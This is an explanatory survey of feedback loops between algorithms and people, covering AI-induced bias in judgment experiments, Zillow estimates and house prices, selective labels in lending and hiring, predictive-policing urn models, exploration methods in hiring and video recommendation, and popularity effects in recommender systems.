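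The difference came partly from the stronger bias in the network's answers and partly from participants' greater trust in answers they believed came from an AI. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, participants switched in 32% of disagreements, almost as often as with the real network. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the rate was 17%. In both cases, participants chose "more sad" about 55% of the time by the last block, compared with 61% when the network was correctly labeled.

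The original bias was about 3 points, and the new participants' answers moved by 6 points on average and more than 11 by the last block. That would mean a gain of roughly 2 to 4 over one turn, enough for the bias to grow. But the researchers did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so they did not observe a second turn. The bias also has a ceiling, since people can choose "more sad" at most 100% of the time, and it is not known how long people keep a bias learned this way.

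Machines can also make people's judgments more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, then saw estimates from simple programs. One program was always right, and another overestimated by about 25 points on average. People's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after working with the accurate program, and their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points after working with the biased one. These participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the measured influence was the same. The effects were larger when other participants spent five blocks with only one program: the accurate program reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one added 5.0 points of bias.

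Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked to pick the likeliest financial manager from a set of six faces. They chose a white man 32% of the time before briefly viewing the generated images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such increase.

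### A model of overconfident house prices

People buying or selling a house have much more at stake than participants in an experiment, and they can ask agents and neighbours for advice. They also see algorithmic estimates such as the Zestimate, which the American property website Zillow publishes for about 104 million homes. Zestimates are based partly on recent prices of similar homes, so if they influence those prices, they also influence later Zestimates.

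Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Buyers and sellers combine their own valuation of a home with the displayed estimate:

final valuation = (1 − α) × own valuation + α × displayed estimate

Reliance, α, is the weight people give the estimate. Suppose a home would sell for $500,000 if nobody saw an estimate, but a website displays $520,000. If reliance is 0.2, the expected sale price is $504,000. The website compares its estimate with that price and records an error of $16,000, although the true error, measured against the $500,000 price, is $20,000.

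In general, the sale price moves toward the estimate by a fraction α, so the measured error shrinks to (1 − α) times its original size. In the model, people then use the measured error to decide how much to rely on the estimate:

α = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (measured error)²]

People give an algorithm's estimate half the weight when its measured error equals the typical error of their own valuations. As the measured error falls, they rely on the estimate more, which moves sale prices closer to the estimate and reduces the measured error again. The table shows two algorithms with initial measured errors of $20,000 and about $14,100, assuming people's own valuations have a typical error of $10,000.

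| Round | Reliance, first algorithm | Measured error | Reliance, second algorithm | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 | 0.53 | $6,700 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 | 0.69 | $4,300 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1.00 | $0 |

The true errors hardly change. In Malik and Manzoor's example, the first algorithm's true error is still about $18,700 when its measured error has fallen to $10,000. The second algorithm eventually appears perfect because people sell at whatever price it displays, but its prices still differ from what homes would have sold for without it.

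In this model, the more accurate algorithm leads to the worse outcome. If the algorithm's initial measured error is less than about twice people's own error, people always end up relying on it fully. Their own knowledge then stops affecting sale prices, so those prices give the algorithm no new information about what buyers value. This doesn't happen with a poor algorithm, because people ignore it enough for their own knowledge to keep influencing prices.

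This need not make house prices as a whole rise or fall. Malik and Manzoor assume that pricing mistakes are unrelated from one home to another, and they state that their model produces no bubbles. A mistake about one home fades as long as sellers also use other information. Reliance on the estimates still grows, as does confidence in their accuracy.

In Malik and Manzoor's data, people appear to rely on Zestimates much less than the formula implies. Average reliance is 15%, so a $10,000 increase in the displayed estimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500. Malik and Manzoor cite older studies that put the typical error in people's own valuations at 5.3%, 14% and 16%, and calculate an average Zestimate error of 4.36% in early 2021. With these figures, the formula gives a reliance of 60% to 93%. The error measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. People or their agents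 may distrust the published accuracy.

### What happened on Zillow

Zestimates, Zillow's estimates of home values, could correlate with sale prices without influencing buyers or sellers, because a better house has a higher value on both measures. Zillow updated its algorithm three times in 2019, which suddenly changed the estimates for most homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) used these changes to separate the influence of the estimates from the quality of the houses. The researchers collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

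Suppose an update raises the estimated prices of homes with certain features by 3%. If sellers of those homes immediately start asking for more, the new estimates are a likely cause. This inference assumes that people did not start valuing those features differently at the same time for another reason.

Fu and colleagues found that a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% among homes listed within about a month of an update. For buyers, they found that a 1% higher estimate displayed after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%, holding the list price constant. They found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how long it took.

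The buyer result is less certain than the seller result. It comes from 1,059 sales, compared with more than 17,000 listings, and excludes Austin because Texas does not require disclosure of sale prices. When the researchers left out the June update, the effect fell to 0.054% and was no longer statistically significant.

All of these effects are below one, so an error should shrink as it passes from the estimate to the list price, the sale price, and then the estimates for other homes. Fu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 similar homes, raising all the estimates by 20% on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Fu and colleagues call the jump short-lived, but anyone who bought in the first few weeks would still have overpaid.

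The simulation may also make errors fade too fast. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the sale price depends on a baseline and the direct effect of the updated estimate, so a high list price does not itself raise the sale price. In their data, however, a 1% higher list price goes with a 0.94% higher sale price. If that whole association were causal, a 1% error in the original estimate would raise the sale price by about 0.7%. The error would still shrink, but the effect would be more than eight times the direct effect. Malik and Manzoor's figure of 15% for the effect on sale prices suggests that the true effect is much lower than 0.7%, perhaps because buyers bargain down many of the inflated list prices.

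Fu and colleagues then looked for the same fading in actual sale prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. They identified homes listed before the declaration that found buyers after it. These homes sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their list prices in some zip codes and unexpectedly low prices in others. They then compared later sales in the two groups of zip codes, adjusting for the characteristics of the homes and areas.

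List prices were about 4% higher in the first group in May and June, and 5% higher in July and August. The gap fell to 2–3% for the rest of the year and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in sale prices was about 5% in May and June, then shrank. By the end of the year, sale prices were slightly lower in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against a loop strong enough to make local shocks grow. It is less informative about how much the Zestimate prolonged them, because homes in both groups had Zestimates and there was no similar market without them for comparison. The later estimates are also imprecise. The gap in list prices for November and December was 2.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either no gap or one as large as in the summer.

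### Errors that do not cancel

Pricing errors in Fu and colleagues' simulation fade partly through averaging. If 100 similar homes each have an independent pricing error of about $20,000, some will be priced too high and others too low, and the error in their average will be about $2,000. If the algorithm overvalues all of them by $20,000, the average is also $20,000 too high. The researchers acknowledge that random errors averaging zero had little effect on prices in their simulations, while a shared error affected the whole market until it faded.

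Malik and Manzoor explain why bargaining doesn't remove a shared error. They imagine a painting worth $100 and a crowd whose private valuations range from $80 to $120. People resolve much of their disagreement by talking to one another, and the painting sells for between $96 and $104. If everyone first sees an algorithmic price of $110 and gives it half the weight, their valuations and the sale price cluster around $105. They agree more closely than before, but nobody has an independent view that could expose the error.

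An algorithm used across a whole country is a likely source of shared errors. The updates that Fu and colleagues used in their study show that one company can easily change most estimates in a city at once. Their results concern one-off disturbances, but if the algorithm consistently overvalues a certain kind of home, each version adds the error again. A recurring error of $10,000 would build up to about $11,800 with an effect of 0.15 per turn, and to about $33,000 with an effect of 0.7.

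Even an inaccurate estimate can be useful, because it reduces disagreement about what a home is worth. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) summarises a study of 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh. Using a model of the local market, Fu and four other researchers calculated that the Zestimate increased sellers' profits by 4.36% on average and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. Although the estimates were less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, sellers there gained slightly more than those in richer ones because people had been less certain about prices to begin with.

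These gains are consistent with Malik and Manzoor's study, in which a painting also sells within a narrower range once people see the algorithm's price. Whether people benefit depends on how large the shared error is compared with the disagreement it replaces. The Pittsburgh results suggest that people there have benefited on balance, though the results depend on a model of the market without Zestimates.

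### Why published accuracy flatters the estimate

In March 2022, according to Fu and colleagues, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes, meaning that half of its estimates in each group were within that percentage of the sale price.

The first figure is so much lower mainly because Zillow adds the list price to its calculation once a home goes on sale. In Fu and colleagues' Pittsburgh data, the average estimate was about $223,000 before listing and $249,000 afterwards, close to the average list price of $253,000. List prices are a good guide to sale prices, since sellers and their agents know things about a home that aren't in the algorithm's data, such as a recent renovation.

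Suppose Zillow estimates a home's value at $500,000. The owner lists it at $550,000, Zillow raises the estimate to $545,000, and the home sells for $540,000. The final estimate is off by less than 1%, but the original was off by more than 7%. The final error is a fair measure of how well Zillow can predict the sale price of a listed home, but a poor measure of how accurate its estimate was before the owner set a price, which is what matters to someone deciding how much to ask.

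The error figure for homes not on the market avoids this problem, but the owner may have seen the estimate before choosing a list price. If sale prices move 15% of the way toward the estimate, a measured error of 6.9% means the estimate was off by about 8.1% from the price the home would otherwise have sold for, and the gap between the two errors would be larger if prices moved further.

Zillow also displays a range around each estimate. After a major update in June 2021, the average width of that range grew from 22.7% to 24.7% of the estimate, while the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow and that Zillow corrected them, though they accept that this does not confirm their theory.

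A more reliable test would compare the estimates with sale prices that the estimates had not influenced. Zillow could hide the estimates for a random sample of homes, but buyers and sellers of those homes would lose whatever benefit the estimates give them, and they might still see prices of similar homes that Zillow's estimates had influenced. Malik and Manzoor consider several ways to correct the algorithm's overconfidence and conclude that all of them would make its prices less visible. They doubt that platforms would do this, since it may conflict with how platforms make money.

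## Decision systems that choose their own data, and exploration as a remedy

Every home sale gives Zillow a price to compare with its estimate, even if the estimate influenced that price. A lender, however, sees whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Machine learning researchers call recorded outcomes "labels" and say the lender's data have "selective labels" because its lending decisions determined which applicants have a recorded outcome.

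Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90%. Its model predicts 95% for restaurant owners, who repay 85% of the time, and 85% for recent immigrants, who would repay 95% of the time. The lender gives loans to restaurant owners, sees the defaults, and lowers its estimate for them in the next version. It gives no loans to recent immigrants, so it never gets the repayment data that could raise its estimate for them, however often it retrains. The problem doesn't show up in the lender's accuracy figures either, because they cover only the people it approved.

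Employers have the same gap in their records, because they see interview outcomes only for the applicants they invite. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways of filling it. Some developers train a model to predict which applicants a recruiter would pick. Others count every applicant who was not interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired. Both methods label every applicant by assuming the recruiter's decision was correct.

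### Two districts and an urn

Police officers find crimes only where they patrol, and some police forces send patrols where software forecasts that crime is likely. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this practice with an urn, a container of coloured balls that probability theorists use to study processes whose past outcomes affect later ones. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A, and black balls for crimes recorded in B.

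1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A and a black ball to B.
2. The officer finds a crime with a fixed probability, which is the true crime rate of that district.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the rate is 10% in both districts, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of past patrols. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and is equally likely to find a crime in either district, so the next new ball has a 60% chance of being red. On average, the share of red balls stays at 60%, which means the gain is one and the imbalance in the old records persists without growing.

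In any single run, chance moves the share up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls, the share will usually end up between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The records never show that the two districts are the same, but they would if the officer tossed a coin each morning to decide where to go.

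If the rate in B is instead 11% and the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, 52.4% of new balls are black at first, which is B's share of the crime (11 out of 21). But as the urn fills with black balls, the officer goes to B more often, and B's higher rate counts a second time. When 52.4% of patrols go to B, 54.8% of new balls are black, and when 54.8% of patrols go there, 57.1% are. The ratio of B's new records to A's is always a tenth higher than the ratio of patrols, so the process can settle only when every patrol goes to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that it converges to that state with probability 1.

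That proof is about the long run. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and no ball is ever discarded, it would take more than a trillion recorded crimes before 90% of patrols went to B. Patrols concentrate much faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records, as real forecasting software usually does.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016. The true rates came from a public survey of drug use. In this version, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on the survey, the first of the two districts with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols sent to the pair, but within 1,000 simulated days it received nearly all of them.

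The Oakland data also show that starting counts can be very misleading. The top-ranked district had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen district had 7, so the urn model initially sent about 99% of patrols to the first. According to the survey-based estimates, the correct share was 61%.

### What crime reports change

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn every day for both districts. If reports track the true crime rate, patrols no longer all end up in one district, but the district with more crime still gets too many of them. The table gives the long-run results of their formula.

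| Crime rates in A and B | B's share of crime | B's share of patrols, no reports | Reports have 10% of the weight | Reports have 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 30% | 75% | 100% | 95.3% | 82.3% |

When reports have half the weight and the districts' rates are close, the error is about one percentage point, which hardly matters. The error is larger when the districts differ more, and Ensign and colleagues point out that this is when police have most reason to use forecasts.

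Their remedy is to discount crimes that officers found in places they visited often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should discard 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Over 1,000 days with rates of 10% and 11%, officers would find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Discarding would leave 9 and 9.9, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. The police do not discount residents' reports, since patrols did not determine which of those they received. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to people who were less likely to be in the sample.

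The method filters the data that goes into the software without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on a version of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the split between districts varied widely from one run to the next, while with it the split fluctuated around the correct figure. Some noise is unavoidable because the filter discards most of the data (in the example above, it keeps about 19 crimes out of 101).

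The remedy generously assumes that officers and residents both record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and that their solution might then fail. If officers in A search people more aggressively and so find twice the share of the drugs there, A will still look twice as bad after correcting for the number of visits.

### What is known about real patrols

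The urn is a model and the Oakland patrols were simulated, but a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested a real deployment from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a crime analyst picked them on the others, and the officers did not know which had picked them.

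In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that the ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Both arrests and crimes inside the boxes were about twice as common when the algorithm had chosen the boxes. The share of crimes leading to an arrest was about the same in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5%, against 14.9%). Brantingham and Mohler were on the team that developed the algorithm, although the random assignment limits how much that could affect the comparison.

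This is reassuring about what officers did on a given day, but the trial could not have detected a runaway loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so if patrols distorted the crime records, both would then have worked from the distorted records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not look at where police were concentrated after long use.

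The Los Angeles algorithm also differed from the simplest urn in its data. It used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, most of which victims report, and did not use arrests. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any loop would then send police toward places where residents are asking for them. They are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests or crimes that police look for at their own discretion. But reports are also incomplete. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which software predicted fewer crime hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

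Patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model ignores. In the Los Angeles trial, average patrol time in the algorithm's boxes was associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, compared with 3.5% for the analysts' boxes, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that either method was better. If patrols deter burglars, residents of heavily patrolled areas will have fewer burglaries to report, and software that uses those reports will send fewer patrols there next time. This effect has a negative gain, so it would work against the concentration of patrols.

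Abandoning the software might not remove the loop. Many police forces already used hot spots policing, which sends officers to places where a simple map shows many past crimes. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of both methods in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive systems around 2018. Both methods developed a bias through feedback. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate at first, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. With some methods and data, the simulated police concentrated on White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

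### Trying the uncertain option

Discounting crimes from frequently visited districts works only if officers sometimes visit the others. If every patrol goes to A, the police have no records from B to weight more heavily. The urn model always leaves some chance of drawing either colour, but Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. To learn about the other areas, the police would have to send some patrols there even though the forecast does not justify them.

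Exploration means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn from its outcome, even though another option is expected to do better now. Its opposite is exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on current evidence. The simplest way to explore is at random. For example, a lender could approve a random one in every hundred applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. But random selection is as likely to pick an applicant the lender already knows a lot about as one it knows almost nothing about.

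The upper-confidence rule encourages exploration of uncertain options by scoring each option as its estimated quality plus a bonus for uncertainty, then choosing the one with the highest score. Suppose a firm is choosing which of two groups of applicants to interview, and estimates from past interviews that it would hire 30% ± 1% of the first group and 25% ± 10% of the second. If it relied on the estimates alone, it would always interview the first group and get no new evidence about the second. Under the upper-confidence rule, the first group scores 31% and the second 35%, so the firm interviews the second.

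If the margins are 95% ranges, the first estimate is based on about 8,000 past interviews and the second on only about 70. If the true figure for the second group is 0.25, then after about 130 more interviews its margin shrinks to 0.06, its score falls to 0.31, and it loses its advantage. By then the firm has made six or seven fewer hires than it would have made from the first group. If the true figure is 0.35, the firm discovers a better group and makes five extra hires per hundred interviews for as long as it keeps recruiting.

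When a system chooses options only by their predicted value, an estimate that is too low may never be corrected, because the system may not choose that option again and collect new data on it. The upper-confidence rule uses an optimistic estimate of each option's value instead. If that estimate is too high, choosing the option produces the data that corrects it.

### Choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science, all made to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from the application alone, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

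The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both started from the same model, which they trained on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The first algorithm used supervised learning, the ordinary method of fitting a model to labelled examples, and chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The second used the upper-confidence rule. Its score for an applicant with features *x* was

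score(*x*) = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus(*x*)

The bonus is larger for an applicant whose features are unusual in the training data, particularly if a feature hardly varies there. It depends on education, work history and other features as well as race and sex. The researchers went through the 2018 and 2019 applications in rounds of 100. After each round, they added new outcomes to each algorithm's data and retrained the algorithm.

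| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share the company would hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Upper-confidence rule | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Supervised learning gave them less than half the share of interviews that recruiters did, while the upper-confidence rule gave them more than twice the recruiters' share. Nobody had instructed the upper-confidence rule to increase diversity. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from it, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the hiring rate fell slightly.

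Li and colleagues also tried supervised learning with a quota that matched interviews to the mix of applicants. Only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. The researchers attribute the low rate to the quota, which forced the algorithm to take a fixed number from each group in every round even if the best candidates arrived unevenly.

These hiring rates are estimates because the study also has selective labels. The researchers know the outcomes only for people whom recruiters interviewed. Suppose an algorithm wanted to interview 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them. The researchers could use the results for those five, but would have to infer the other 45 from interviewees with similar applications. If recruiters had seen something promising in the five that isn't in the data, the estimate for the other 45 would be too high.

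To check for this, Li and colleagues used the fact that the company assigned applications to recruiters at random and that some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the people who got past a strict one should have done better at interview, but they did not. The researchers also made a comparison using only people who had been interviewed, whose outcomes were known and did not have to be inferred. The company hired 16.6% of those whom the upper-confidence rule ranked in the top half and a model of the recruiters' preferences did not, but only 6.3% of those with the opposite rankings. This is good evidence that both algorithms would have chosen better than the recruiters, at least by the company's own standard. It is much less clear whether the people it hired were good at the job, since only a few hundred had performance ratings.

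The evidence for exploration itself is weaker. Exploration is meant to improve later choices, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the real 16-month test. An algorithm that can add only five results out of 50 to its data will learn slowly. In the real data, exploring led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than plain prediction, though this gap had closed by the end of the period.

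The researchers demonstrated learning in a simulation that raised the quality of one group of applicants during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. When that group was Black applicants, the upper-confidence rule quickly shifted to selecting them for interviews. Supervised learning caught up much later because it seldom selected the applicants whose interviews would have shown that its estimate was out of date. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the upper-confidence rule selected far fewer of its members, so the increase in diversity may not last.

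### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

Recommendation systems have selective labels too, since a service can't tell whether people would like a video that it never shows them. It collects more data on popular videos and little or none on new ones. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe experiments they ran in 2023 to measure the value of exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms, which had billions of users.

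Technology companies normally evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives one random group of users the new version and another group the old one. When the change adds exploration, the test measures the harm but misses much of the benefit. Users with the new version see more untested videos, some of them bad, and may watch less. If they discover a good one, the system recommends it to both groups. The Los Angeles police trial had the same weakness, because both methods shared one set of records.

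Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of the videos, with exploration, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%, without exploration. Discoveries made in the first group then stay in that group. The share of videos has to match the share of users, because 5% of users exploring the entire library would spread their attention too thinly to change anything. The researchers also kept all of a creator's videos on the same side of the split.

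On the exploring side, the system reserved some places in the feed for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places after a certain number of positive interactions, and only later interactions counted toward the results. Otherwise, exploration would have appeared to succeed simply because it showed the videos more often.

With exploration, 119.4% more videos received over 100 positive interactions within a week, and 58.5% more received over 1,000. Over three months, exploration increased the number of videos passing 10,000 interactions by 48.2%, one million by 51.0% and ten million by 53.8%. Since about half as many again became very popular, exploration did more than give a little attention to videos that few people wanted. The gap also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the group with exploration making more videos that found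 an audience.

Having more successful videos doesn't necessarily make users happier, because people have limited time and some of the new hits probably took attention from established ones. To link the number of available videos to user satisfaction, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the library from each user in one group for four weeks. Fewer of these users were active and satisfied each day, according to predicted answers to a satisfaction survey. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to how much of the library the researchers had hidden.

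Su and colleagues infer from this that using exploration to enlarge the set of successful videos would make users more satisfied. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because hiding videos that people already enjoy is not the exact reverse of helping unknown ones succeed. They also accept that the benefit may level off once the library is large enough.

They obtained more direct evidence from a six-week test of another exploration method. The system calculated a range of plausible scores for each video and user, drew one score at random from each range, and ranked the videos by these draws. A video with a more uncertain score has a wider range, so its draw is occasionally high enough for the system to show it. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new they were, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied users also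 rose steadily, even though this was an ordinary test that split only the users. Exploration apparently helped some people right away by showing them subjects that were new to them.

### Who pays for exploration

A company that recruits every year benefits later from what it learned in its early interviews. On a recommendation platform, however, the person who tries an unknown film risks sitting through a bad one, while the benefit goes to people who later read the reviews. Exploration there is therefore a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, and users left to themselves explore too little. They may even hold back on purpose and wait for others to go first.

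In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2015) ask what a platform that wants the best for its users overall should recommend if it can't pay them to explore. They conclude that it should mix some new products it has no evidence for with products it knows to be good.

Their simplest model has two groups of viewers, one arriving after the other. Say that a viewer gains 0.5 from watching a good film and loses 0.5 from watching a bad one. Of 100 new films, 40 are good, so nobody would watch one without further information. The platform's own research identifies 4 of the good ones. If the platform recommends only those, each viewer in both groups watches all 4 and gains 2.

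Instead, the platform can recommend the 4 films to everyone and each of the other 96 to a random sixth of the first group. Each early viewer then gets 20 recommendations, 4 known to be good and 16 being tested. On average, 6 of those 16 are good, so half of the 20 are good, which is just enough to make the recommendations worth following. The early viewers' reactions identify 6 more good films, so each later viewer watches 10 good films and gains 5. The early viewers gain nothing, so the total across the two groups is 5, compared with 4 under honest recommendations.

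The platform can test the films on at most a sixth of people. If it tested them on more, fewer than half of its recommendations would be good, and viewers would stop following all of them, including the genuine ones.

In the full model, users arrive continuously and the limit changes over time. Immediately after a film's release, hardly any good news can have arrived, so users would not believe a recommendation and the platform can test the film on almost nobody. As time passes, users find it more plausible that a recommendation reflects real information, so the platform can over-recommend to a larger share of them. Meanwhile, if no good news arrives, the platform lowers its estimate of the chance that the film is good. It stops over-recommending abruptly once the value of further testing no longer outweighs the harm to viewers. In one example from Che and Hörner, the film has a 50% chance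 of being good at its release. Over-recommendation starts at zero, rises to about 31% of users, and ends when the estimated chance has fallen to about 35%.

The schedule changes with the setting. If everyone sees the same public rating, the platform starts recommending the film without evidence at a random moment and continues until the same stopping point, so learning is slower on average. If users can postpone their decision, the platform withholds all recommendations at first, then tests the film on many people in a short burst and tapers off, which discourages users from waiting for others to try it. If users differ in how much they lose by watching a bad film and the platform can't observe this, being completely honest with them may work best.

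Che and Hörner point out that search engines occasionally move little-known sites up their rankings and that some product ratings seem too high. Both observations fit their theory, but they have other explanations, such as sellers posting fake reviews.

The scheme works by withholding information from the people who do the testing, except where honesty is best. Users know that some recommendations are tests but not which ones, and in the film example none would watch a film marked as a test. Che and Hörner argue that a user who loses by testing one product gains from other people's tests of older products, which would make the burden roughly even for someone who uses the platform often. Whether it is right to test products on people this way is a separate question. Platforms can also recruit testers openly, as Amazon did when it gave free products to selected reviewers. Che and Hörner consider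 such schemes limited, perhaps because it is hard to verify that reviewers try products properly and report on them honestly.

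## Recommendation systems, popularity and changing tastes

A recommendation system that does no exploration mostly shows items that already have favourable data. This can change what people choose, either because their tastes change or because they see different items while their tastes stay the same. A platform records plays and purchases but not tastes, so it is hard to tell from the data which has happened.

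### How a lucky start becomes a hit

A hypothetical video service has 1,000 viewers, each of whom watches one of two equally good films every month. Four hundred choose for themselves and split evenly between the films, and the other 600 watch whichever film the service recommends. In the first month, film A happens to get 600 plays and film B gets 400. Plays in later months depend on how the service turns these counts into recommendations.

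If the system recommends each film in proportion to last month's plays, 60% of the 600 people who follow its recommendations watch A in the second month. That gives A 360 plays, plus 200 from people who choose for themselves. A was 100 plays above an even split and is now 60 above it, so the gain is 0.6 and the lead fades.

Ranked lists often favour the leader more strongly, because people tend to click whatever is at the top. If the service recommends films in proportion to the square of their plays, A gets 69% of the recommendations in the second month and its lead grows. Squaring doubles the effect of a small lead on recommendations, so the gain is 1.2. In the extreme case, the service recommends only last month's most-played film.

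| Month | A's plays, if recommendations are proportional to plays | Proportional to plays squared | Only the most-played film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 560 | 615 | 800 |
| 3 | 536 | 631 | 800 |
| 4 | 522 | 648 | 800 |
| 5 | 513 | 663 | 800 |
| Eventually | 500 | 724 | 800 |

A's plays level off even when its lead grows, because half of the 400 independent viewers always watch B. The two films are equally good, and B would have ended up with 724 or 800 plays if chance had put it ahead in the first month. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the same problem in simulations of a common type of recommender. The simulated people chose according to fixed tastes, yet an item's popularity varied widely between runs.

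### Variety within one person's choices and between people

Recommending bestsellers can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. Suppose three customers of a bookshop each buy two books, all different. The shop then recommends the same three bestsellers to everyone, and each customer buys those plus one book that no one else buys. Each customer now buys four titles instead of two, but any two customers, who previously had no books in common, share three of their five titles. The bestsellers account for nine of the twelve new sales.

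Researchers often measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people bought divided by the number that either bought. In the bookshop, the index rises from 0 to 0.6. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales.

A music service can also narrow what each person hears while keeping groups of listeners different, for example by playing only jazz to jazz fans and only metal to metal fans. This is closer to what people usually mean by a "filter bubble". A claim that recommendations increase or reduce "diversity" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the term refers to the variety each person hears or to the differences between groups.

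### Two years of simulated shopping

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, measured both kinds. They started with about a million real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers, in 1,561 product categories such as vitamins, and simulated two further years of shopping. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items. The researchers varied the adoption rate (the chance that a purchase comes from the recommended list) from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, and retrained each algorithm every month.

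At higher adoption rates, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly, but with most algorithms total sales became more concentrated. The average Gini coefficient for one person's purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. The buying habits of customers who bought least hardly changed, probably because the algorithms had too little data to personalise their recommendations.

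The effect on similarity between customers depended heavily on the algorithm. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and overlap between customers rose by as much as 110%. MultiVAE also made customers much more alike, while BPR and SpectralCF had a smaller effect. Overlap fell slightly with Item-KNN and by up to 33% with NeuMF. NeuMF also predicted purchases most accurately, so in this test accuracy did not require customers to become more alike.

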